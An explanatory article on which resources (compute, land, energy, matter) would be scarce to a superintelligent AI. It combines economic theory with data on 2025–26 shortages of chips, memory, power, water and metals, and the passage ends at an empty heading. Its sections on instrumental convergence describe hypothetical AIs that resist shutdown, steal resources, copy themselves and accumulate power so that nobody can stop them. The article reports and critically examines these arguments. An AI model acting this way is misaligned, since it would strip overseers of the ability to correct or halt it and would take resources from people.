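# Which resources would be scarce to a superintelligent AI: matter, land, energy or compute

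## What does it mean for a resource to be scarce to an AI?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science, engineering and planning. It would still run on chips, which need power, space and materials. Economists who study advanced AI want to know which of these inputs would limit an economy run by such systems, because the owners of that input would collect much of the income. People who worry about the safety of such systems also want to know, because a superintelligence would have the most reason to take from humans the inputs it lacked most. The usual candidates for the scarcest input are compute, land, energy and matter.

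### Scarcity and price

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses the economic definition of scarcity, under which a good is scarce whenever its price is above zero. A positive price shows that using a unit for one purpose means giving up another. Table salt is plentiful and cheap, so it wouldn't be called scarce in everyday speech, but it is scarce in this sense because it has a positive price. Korinek's example is a hundred million dollars, which can pay for training the next AI system or for relieving hunger in Africa, but not for both.

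Korinek therefore dismisses the idea, popular in Silicon Valley and partly borrowed from science fiction, that advanced AI will bring a "post-scarcity" economy. In a later lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, he imagines telling people in 1800 that their descendants would be 20 times richer, which they would have found inconceivable. By their standards, today's rich countries come close to post-scarcity, yet prices are still positive.

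How resources are used depends on relative prices, meaning how much of one thing a buyer gives up to get another. If every price and every income halved overnight, nobody would be better off. Relative prices cannot all fall together, because if a robot comes to cost half as much land as before, a plot of land costs twice as many robots. Korinek thinks that computers, robots and human labour may become relatively cheaper, while housing, energy and food become relatively more expensive.

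Much of the writing on scarcity after advanced AI is about what will be scarce to human consumers. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will shift their spending to goods and services whose value depends on the person who provides them, such as teaching, care, hospitality and craft. In an experiment he cites, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated print by 21%. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) points to the record 159 million people who went to Live Nation's concerts in 2025.

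All this may be right about people, but it doesn't settle what would be scarce to a superintelligence, because an AI that runs factories or proves theorems has no obvious use for a handwritten note on a coffee cup. The two questions are still related. Imas grants in a footnote that land, energy and compute may also absorb a great deal of income, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that human spending will move toward status and proof of human origin while rents accrue to, among other things, the physical resources that run the models.

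### Four inputs, one inside another

Compute is the capacity to perform calculations, usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Land means area and location, including the area needed to collect sunlight and release heat. Energy here means free energy, the part of a store of energy that can do work. This excludes heat at the temperature of the surroundings, which no engine can run on. Matter means materials such as silicon, copper and steel, and ultimately mass of any kind.

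Some of these resources are needed to supply others. Compute is made of matter, runs on energy and takes up land. Supplying energy requires land for solar panels and matter for turbines and fuel. A high price for compute can therefore reflect a shortage of another resource. For example, the owner of a data centre with racks of chips but no grid connection will pay a lot for a working chip because there is no power to run the ones already installed.

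Resources also differ in whether the economy can make more of them. Chips, robots and factories are reproducible factors, while the surface of the Earth and the mass of the solar system are fixed factors. When Korinek wrote, one of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips cost around $60,000, partly because few plants could produce it. He was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years, but he expects no such fall for land. He also suggests that machines may eventually settle beyond Earth, which would leave matter or energy as the last fixed factor. Whether a resource counts as fixed depends on the period considered, since the world's stock of chips is nearly fixed over a month but not over twenty years.

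The distinction matters because of rent, the income an owner earns from an input whose supply cannot grow when its price rises. When demand for chips rises, high profits lead companies to build new factories, which shrinks those profits, but the owner of land in a particular place keeps the gain from rising demand because no one can supply more land there.

An input can be fixed in supply without being scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy whose stock of chips never grows, while better technology keeps increasing the work each chip can do. The rent on the chips shrinks toward zero if buyers want only a set amount of output, but it persists if the chips put a hard ceiling on output and buyers keep wanting more than the ceiling allows.

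Song has a similar result for land. In the model, automation raises land rents only if it lowers total spending on automated goods. If the price of those goods halves and people buy three times as many, the automated sector uses more resources than before, and people have less left to spend on land. Song's figures come from simulations with invented inputs, and AI tools did much of the algebra, so the preprint is weak evidence about any real economy. But the land result is easy to check by hand. The model assumes that people spend on land a fixed multiple of what they spend on everything else outside the automated sector, so when that sector takes more, spending on both must fall.

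### How the scarce input has changed before

Korinek describes the economic history of the world with three production functions, each giving the output Y that an economy gets from its inputs. In all three, A is the level of technology and F describes how the inputs combine.

For the centuries before the Industrial Revolution he writes

Y = A F(T, L)

where T is land and L is labour. Technology barely improved and land was fixed, while people, in the cold language of economics, were reproducible. Population grew until one more worker on the same fields produced just enough to stay alive. An extra pair of hands was worth almost nothing beyond its keep, and land was the most valuable input. In the lecture Korinek adds the political consequence, which is that power lay with the lords who controlled the land.

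The industrial economy has a different form:

Y = A F(K, L)

Here K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Machines multiplied and technology improved, but the number of workers grew slowly by comparison. Labour became the bottleneck, and Korinek credits this for the roughly 20-fold rise in workers' earnings in advanced countries. The equation leaves out land because land stopped limiting output, though it never became free.

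For the third age he assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at intellectual tasks across the board, together with robots that can do any physical work. The function becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines in the form of AI compute and robots. The plus sign carries most of the argument. It makes a unit of M do exactly what a unit of human labour does, so a wage cannot stay above the cost of the machine that would do the same job. Since compute and robots can build more compute and robots, every input that matters has become reproducible, and Korinek concludes that fixed factors no longer stand in the way of growth.

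That conclusion follows because the equation has no term for the land under the server farms, the electricity, or the metal in the robots. Korinek considers these later, when he discusses the parts of capital that nobody can reproduce. In the lecture, he says he is unsure which of them would be the bottleneck. He mentions energy and certain rare earths as possibilities, but none seems to him the obvious one. He is confident only that "whatever is the bottleneck will be the most valuable."

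The history is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for a law because it contains only one completed change of bottleneck, from land to labour. Any later change, including the end of labour as the bottleneck, is a forecast.

### Shadow prices

An agent that controls everything it uses and trades with nobody has no market prices to consult, but it still faces trade-offs. A resource's shadow price measures how scarce it is to such an agent. The shadow price is how much more of its goal the agent would achieve with one more unit of the resource.

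Suppose an AI needs one chip and one kilowatt of power for each unit of output. With 100 chips and 60 kilowatts, it can produce 60 units, and 40 chips sit idle. One more chip would also sit idle, so the shadow price of a chip is zero. One more kilowatt would let the AI use an idle chip and produce one more unit, so the shadow price of a kilowatt is one unit of output. Energy is therefore scarce to this AI and chips are not, however expensive or intricate the chips are.

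If the agent instead has 150 kilowatts and the same chips, it produces 100 units and has 50 kilowatts left over. Another chip would let it produce one more unit, but another kilowatt would not increase its output. The value of the same chips therefore depends on what other resources the agent has.

Koopmans's Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), states the rule that applies here: "Every good used below the limit of its availability has a zero price." The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who shared the prize, had worked out such valuations in 1939 for planning production.

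Koopmans also observes that a real problem of choice arises only when there is more than one way to get the same output. The example so far has only one, which is why the values jump between zero and one. If the AI can also run chips at half speed, on a quarter of a kilowatt each, it can make one unit of output from two chips and half a kilowatt. With 100 chips and 60 kilowatts, the best plan is to make 46⅔ units the fast way and 26⅔ the slow way. This uses all the chips and all the power, and raises output from 60 to 73⅓. An extra chip is now worth a third of a unit, and an extra kilowatt two thirds. Being able to substitute chips for power, even imperfectly, makes chips scarce too and power less scarce than before.

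Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when the inputs can't replace each other at all. In a market economy where it is below one, the input that grows slowest takes a rising share of income. Much of the disagreement over what a superintelligence would run short of is about this number, which nobody has been able to measure because the economy in question does not yet exist.

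### A market, or one planner

Claims about scarcity after advanced AI are based on two different scenarios. One is a market in which many AIs, firms and people trade, and it supports claims about prices, wages and incomes. In a chapter on long-run growth with AGI, Restrepo concludes that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce human work, and that labour's share of income goes to zero. Such a market does not need human customers. Korinek points out in his lecture that machines could run an economy for machines, though he does not recommend it.

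The other picture is a single AI that plans alone. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be one. This picture supports claims about what the AI would build, save or seize, but not about wages or shares of income, because the planner need not pay anyone. The two pictures can overlap, since Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain many independent agents with goals of their own, and those agents might well trade.

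For much of the theory, the difference between a market and a planner matters less than one would expect. Koopmans notes that perfect competition and perfect planning would both lead to an efficient use of resources, though neither occurs in reality. Bentzel, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the same prize, credits him with seeing that a competitive economy can be treated as one very large allocation problem, of the same kind as the chips and kilowatts example. Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, recalls a debate in the Soviet Union over whether land rent should exist when land belonged to the people. He concluded that planners need some such valuation. Land is just as useful without a landlord, and using a field to grow wheat still means not growing something else there.

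Market prices and a lone planner's shadow prices also differ in other ways. Patents give ideas a positive market price even though, as Korinek says, one person's use of an idea takes nothing from anyone else. A lone planner would put a shadow price of zero on another use of an idea it already had. Market prices also depend on who has money to spend. People's wants affect the market price of land because people can bid for it, but they affect a lone planner's shadow price only as far as the planner's goal includes them. Koopmans warns that the neat results fail where larger plants are more productive than small ones, as seems to be the case in chip manufacture, because this undermines competition and makes planning much harder.

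*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) offers a reason to expect a real AI to weigh its resources this consistently. It describes a hospital administrator who has a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. His options include a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and $10,000 of hygiene training that saves a hundred. If he saves as many lives as the budget allows, his choices will look as if he had set a single price on a life, say $500,000, leaving aside projects too large to fit the budget. If no single price fits his choices, he could save more people by spending the same money differently.

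*There are no coherence theorems*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the broader argument, often built on such cases, that any sufficiently advanced AI must end up acting as a maximiser of expected utility. The hospital example shows only that *if* an agent does as well as it can at one goal, its choices imply a value for each of its resources. Those values depend on the goal. For example, an AI with 100 chips and 60 kilowatts that wanted only 50 units of output would put a shadow price of zero on both chips and kilowatts.

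## Would a superintelligence always want more?

If a superintelligence were as easily satisfied as the AI that needed only 50 units of output, no resource would be scarce to it. Most writing on the subject assumes that it would find a use for everything it could get, but that assumption needs an argument.

### Why more resources would serve most goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He uses "drive" for a tendency that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract it, and he counts acquiring resources among these drives. His example in a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that cares only about playing chess. Omohundro expects the robot to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. He also expects it to steal resources and copy itself onto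 other machines. He names space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources. More of them would help with almost any goal, and a goal such as chess gives the robot no reason to care who loses them.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals (things it wants for their own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a highly intelligent agent would not necessarily have modest wants. In a later book, he argues that an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

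*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI with a purely digital goal, such as calculating pi, would want physical resources, because computation depends on physical infrastructure. The AI would want matter and energy to build more hardware, cool it, and launch probes to collect more of both. Similarly, humans have no built-in feelings about what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal.

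A digital goal needs some matter and energy, but not necessarily an unlimited amount. Pi has no last digit, so an AI calculating it could always use another computer. An AI that wanted to solve one particular chess problem could stop once it had the solution.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the agent's power in a state s as

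POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

γ is a number between zero and one that sets how much future rewards count. V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. E is an average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches one.

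If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, because it has to accept whatever reward the off state has. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws.

The main theorem compares options by shuffling rewards among their outcomes. For example, a robot at a fork can take one path to permanent shutdown or another to a hall with three rooms, any of which it can occupy forever. It maximizes its long-run average reward. Four different rewards, whatever their sizes, can be assigned to these four end points in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so the robot avoids shutdown in three quarters of the arrangements. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of them.

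In general, when one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. A player who dies stays in one final state, while a living player can still reach thousands, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

More resources also seem to mean more options. An agent with a gigawatt can do whatever it could do with a kilowatt, by leaving the rest unused, and much else. But Turner and colleagues prove nothing about resources and only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate them at the expense of other agents. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see its whole environment and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and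 covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

Neither result rules out an AI that is content with what it has. The theorem compares how many shuffles strictly favour each option, and ignores ties. If an AI can fully achieve its goal with either a kilowatt or a gigawatt, the two options tie. The count also gives every shuffle equal weight, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may still be hard to specify a goal that avoids bad power-seeking.

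Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, offers a counterexample called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, which the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same. But then counting states is of little use in predicting what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too. The objection also applies to resources. A millionfold increase in energy creates a vast number of new options, but they matter only to an agent whose goal distinguishes between them.

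### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow criticises a different step, the inference that because resources would be useful to an AI, it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible also has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

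Gallow then asks what an AI would do if its desires were random. Each way the world could turn out gets a random score for how well it satisfies the AI, independent of all the other scores. In any single choice between two acts, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings in more resources. But Gallow does find biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and, in many cases, towards preserving current desires.

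The bias towards having more choices later comes closest to an appetite for resources. Suppose an AI is offered a different prize each day until it accepts one. Taking the first prize is best only if the AI prefers it to every later prize, so it will probably wait. But an AI that prefers more choices won't necessarily protect itself or its possessions. In another of Gallow's examples, the AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are random, it is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

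These results depend heavily on the assumption that the scores are independent, which means that how much an AI likes a world with a million paperclips is unrelated to how much it likes a world with a million and one. Under that assumption, an AI would almost never have a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. But people often give machines goals like this, such as earning more profit or proving more theorems, and more resources help with those for the reason Omohundro gave. Gallow's argument shows that a desire for more resources has to come from an AI's goal, not from rationality alone.

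The criticism also matters less for scarcity than for safety. A resource can be scarce to an agent, in the sense of having a positive shadow price, even if the agent never tries to get more of it. Thorstad admits that money would help with many of his goals, so it is scarce to him, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI could have similar scruples, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a system might act differently if it had real power.

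*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney gives an agent random preferences over final outcomes and concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense. However, it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, one AI might gain more from a new power station and another from a million chips. Instrumental convergence therefore can't identify the scarcest resource. Tarsney finds it more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position whatever its goal.

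### What a millionfold increase is worth

How much an agent gains from more resources depends on the shape of its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. Three hypothetical AIs have 100 kilowatts each. The first has linear utility, equal to its number of kilowatts. The second's utility is the natural logarithm of that number. The third has a capped goal that takes 80 kilowatts, and power beyond that adds nothing. Each then receives a million times as much power, or 100 gigawatts.

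| Utility | Gain in utility | Shadow price of a kilowatt afterwards | Lowest chance of winning at which it would bet half its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99,999,900 | Same as before | About 1 in 2 million |
| Logarithmic | 13.8 | One millionth of what it was | About 1 in 21 |
| Capped at 80 kW | 0 | Zero, as before | None short of certainty |

The gains are in different units and can't be meaningfully compared, so the last column compares bets instead. Each AI can risk 50 of its 100 kilowatts for a chance at the millionfold increase. It accepts if the bet raises its expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The linear AI accepts even a very small chance of winning. The logarithmic AI needs a chance p of at least about 4.8%, where p × ln(1,000,000) equals (1 − p) × ln 2. The capped AI refuses, because losing would leave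 it short of 80 kilowatts and winning would gain it nothing.

Additional energy always has some value to the AI with logarithmic utility, but that value falls so low that almost any competing concern would outweigh it. At 100 gigawatts, a small risk or a mild concern for someone else's welfare could stop it from acquiring more.

An AI could also have many goals at once. If 99 of them are capped and one is linear, then once it has achieved the capped ones, it will put every extra kilowatt toward the linear one. Its demand is then unlimited, even if it cares very little about that goal. So we can't conclude that a superintelligence would eventually have enough just because most of its goals are capped.

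### Why a capped agent might keep going

A capped agent may still want more resources to raise its chance of success. Suppose it needs at least one working machine, and each machine has an independent one in ten chance of failing. One machine gives it a 90% chance of success, two give it 99% and three give it 99.9%. Each additional machine adds a tenth as much to that chance as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero.

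A superintelligence might also want more resources to defend itself. Wikipedia's article *Instrumental convergence* reports an argument by Daniel Dewey of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about an AI that simply rewards itself. Dewey argues that even this AI, which seems to need very little, may keep acquiring energy, space and time so that nobody can stop it.

These arguments work only while extra resources add more safety than acquiring them removes. Suppose building each extra machine carries a one in a million risk of provoking someone who would shut down the whole project. A seventh machine would raise the chance of success by only 0.9 in a million, so the agent would stop at six. Backups also don't help with failures that share a cause. If the AI has misunderstood its instructions, a thousand identical machines will all make the same mistake.

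For a superintelligence without serious rivals, taking more resources might carry almost no risk, so risk would limit the most powerful agents least. A designer could instead cap both the amount the AI aims for and the certainty it requires, with a goal such as "make 80 units with a probability of at least 99%". Extra resources would have no value to that agent once it reached 99%. Such a goal is not irrational, but building an AI that has it is a separate problem.

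The resources an agent needs for defence depend on the threat. A fixed amount may be enough against a natural hazard, but an agent whose goals require only limited resources may still have to keep growing if its rivals do.

### Selection among many agents

Even if most AIs were content, the few that weren't could end up controlling most resources. Suppose 1,000 AIs start with one unit each, and 999 never seek more while one doubles its holdings every year from unclaimed supplies. After ten years it has 1,024 units, slightly more than half of all holdings, and after twenty years it has 99.9%.

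*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) develops this idea in an economic model of interstellar colonisation. Colonies settle at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch "seeds" towards new oases. If a colony launches N seeds and an average of one in A survives the journey, each colony at the frontier founds G = N/A new colonies.

If G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, were above one, some colonists could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther and still replace themselves. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This can continue until G falls to one, when each colony puts everything it has into launching seeds. Colonists who behave differently fall behind, so this can happen even if no colonist wants it.

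This selection favours speed over hoarding. In Hanson's model, large amounts of resources would go unused behind the frontier, because the few colonists left there would hurry to catch up instead of starting slow extraction projects. The most valuable resources would be those that colonists could quickly turn into more seeds.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently, that the process lasts long enough, and that nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed oases. Such rights would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Property rights would be much easier to enforce on Earth, where they could stop an expanding AI from seizing resources. But the AI could still buy resources, and agents that reinvested most of their income could gradually acquire most of what others were willing to sell.

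*Space races*, a reply to Hanson from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers colonists who travel very long distances in a single trip. Such long trips leave few generations for selection to act on, so competition might favour different strategies.

A single dominant agent, or singleton, could prevent the process. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) argues that without unified control over the universe, evolution will determine which preferences survive. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton could ration expansion, or send out only colonies that shared its goals and obeyed it. It would then have no competitive reason to expand, though it might still want everything within reach if its own goal had no limit.

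## What limits AI systems today?

No one has built a superintelligence, so the nearest evidence of what one would run short of comes from the companies that build and run today's AI systems. In 2025 and 2026, these companies tried to buy more chips, memory and power than their suppliers could deliver. Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (December 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put electricity first among the constraints on AI and semiconductors second. By November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) was singling out chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

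### Advanced chips

Factories make AI chips by building circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. Few companies can do this at the most advanced level. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives these figures and adds that a flagship Nvidia chip costs about three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation. The higher price shows that buyers will pay a great deal for the best chip available, but not that calculations have become more expensive, because the newer chip also does far more work.

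Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced production processes were in short supply in the third quarter of 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. Packaging, the step that joins finished chips together, was also scarce. It was once little more than a protective case with electrical contacts, but an AI processor now needs its memory right beside it, so TSMC mounts both on a shared base, a technique called CoWoS. One package can hold ten or more chips, sometimes as many as 20, according to NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*.

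The wait for CoWoS chip packaging has grown to eight months, and customers may have to pay up to 20% more for it, according to Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*, a Czech article that relays Taiwanese press reports. But TSMC plans to expand its capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). NDTV puts the industry's 2026 spending on advanced packaging at nearly $28 billion, and cites an unnamed executive who says Nvidia is lending billions to a Taiwanese supplier to add capacity.

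More chip packaging increases demand for silicon, because stacking two or three wafers and adding a shared base both take more of it per chip. Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese wafer maker Formosa Sumco told investors on 26 November 2026 that its plants were running at full capacity and that it had begun to ration its smaller wafers. The company thinks many earlier plans failed to allow for logic chips, memory and packaging all growing at once.

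### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips that passes data to the processor faster and with less power than ordinary memory. South Korea's SK Hynix had 58% of the market by revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and the American company Micron had 21% each. In August 2026 SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected the memory chip shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

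HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and the shortage has spread to all DRAM. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%, according to figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as the year before. Supply is slow to respond to higher prices because a memory factory takes years to build. SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a plant in Indiana that will start volume production in the third quarter of 2029.

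Companies that already own factories are very profitable. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in one quarter, a margin of about 80%.

Other buyers have to make do with less. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes an Arizona defence equipment maker whose supplier diverted its servers to a "more important order", and a laptop company, Framework, that cut the memory in its machines. Framework's cut shows that some users can use less memory when they have to, but AI companies have preferred to pay for it.

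SK Hynix benefits from predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one sign long contracts. It has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani, while Hindustan Times reports that the company has sold out of DRAM and HBM through 2029. Investors are less confident. Memory is worth very little without a data centre to put it in, and by late October 2026 the company's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, partly because delays in building data centres might slow spending on AI.

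### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and Fortune reports the 2025 total as about 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). In its main scenario, the IEA expects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for roughly three quarters of the increase. The forecast would be higher without shortages of chips, memory and power equipment, which are holding down demand for electricity.

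These are large numbers, but the world as a whole isn't running out of electricity. When Van de Graaf wrote, data centres used about 1.5% of the global supply, and AI was expected to account for less than a tenth of the growth in demand this decade. The difficulty is getting so much power to one place. In Ireland, data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and in 2022 Dublin's grid operator stopped accepting new ones unless they could generate their own power.

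Individual AI data centers have become very large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the largest, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, could supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the top three is uncertain because about one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

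Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. If both rates hold, computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times, so each watt supports roughly 40% more computing every year. Better chips therefore save some of the power that the extra computing would otherwise need, but far from all of it.

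Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Connecting to the grid is slower. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian article on the IEA's findings, reports that it takes years in many regions and that deliveries of transformers and gas turbines are also taking longer. Some developers plan to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. In August 2026, they were planning about 180 gigawatts of on-site gas plants in the United States alone, but late turbine deliveries will delay much of that capacity.

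Texas shows how hard it is to measure this kind of shortage. By August 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts of new connections (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), while the state's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres and ordered an audit of the projects in the queue.

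Most of those 474 gigawatts may never be used. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the head of the state's utility regulator as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Some developers request power in several places but mean to build in only one. A recent state law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests, prove that they control a site and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. When a queue costs little to join, its length is weaker evidence of scarcity than a price is.

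In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state's environmental regulator resumed its reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published the audit it planned to present on 10 December. Abbott had already lost his bid for re-election when the reviews resumed. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. A moratorium could delay Texas data centres that already have chips, land and fuel.

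### Water

A large data centre can use millions of gallons of water a day for cooling. Van de Graaf cites a Bloomberg News finding that two thirds of new American data centres since 2022 are in regions already short of water. The power plants that supply data centres use far more water than the centres themselves.

Data centres in Texas used an estimated 49 billion gallons (185 billion litres) of water in 2025 and could use as much as 399 billion gallons by 2030, according to an opinion piece in Fortune. The 2030 figure is the top of a range, and the underlying data are poor. In September 2026, Governor Abbott told the state's water agency to audit data centres' water consumption and penalise those that had failed to report it, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

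A company can't cheaply increase a river's flow, but it can build beside a different river or install cooling that uses less water, though this usually takes more electricity. So far, water has influenced where companies build data centers more than how much they build.

### Refined metals

Data centres need copper for cables, silicon for chips, gallium and germanium for some specialised circuits, and rare earths for the magnets in cooling fans. By 2030 they could use more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year. Van de Graaf, who takes these figures from the IEA, says this is about 2% of world demand. The share for gallium could exceed 10%.

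China refines 80 to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and Fortune puts its share of gallium at about 99%. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium. From late 2024 it also restricted exports of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum, and the prices of many of these metals jumped.

The Earth is not short of silicon or gallium. Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight and is abundant in ordinary sand. Most gallium is a by-product of turning bauxite, a common ore, into aluminium. China's share of gallium production reflects where companies have built refineries, just as TSMC's share of advanced chips reflects where engineers have built chip factories. An export ban can make gallium very expensive in Germany even though the amount in the ground hasn't changed.

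If a mineral is geologically scarce, more refineries wouldn't help much, because miners would still have to dig deeper and process poorer ore for each extra tonne. A shortage caused by concentrated refining can be fixed by building refineries elsewhere, though that may be slow, dirty and unprofitable as long as Chinese producers can undercut newcomers. This distinction doesn't help a company that needs gallium next month, but it matters a great deal to an AI planning over decades.

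### Land

"Land is seldom the limiting factor," Van de Graaf writes. He describes a campus that OpenAI and its partners are planning in Abu Dhabi. It would use 5 gigawatts on 10 square miles, or nearly 200 watts per square metre. The world's data centres have a total capacity of 120 gigawatts, according to Portfolio. At the same density, they would fit on 240 square miles, somewhat less than the area of Singapore. This excludes the land for power plants, and solar plants would need much more land than the data centres themselves.

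Developers compete for land with cheap power, water and fast fibre-optic cables. When such a plot is expensive, it is largely because of these connections. A data centre can also raise other local prices. Kern reports that rents are up by nearly 50% in Abilene, where OpenAI's site stands. However, towns can build more housing.

### Slow supply and fixed supply

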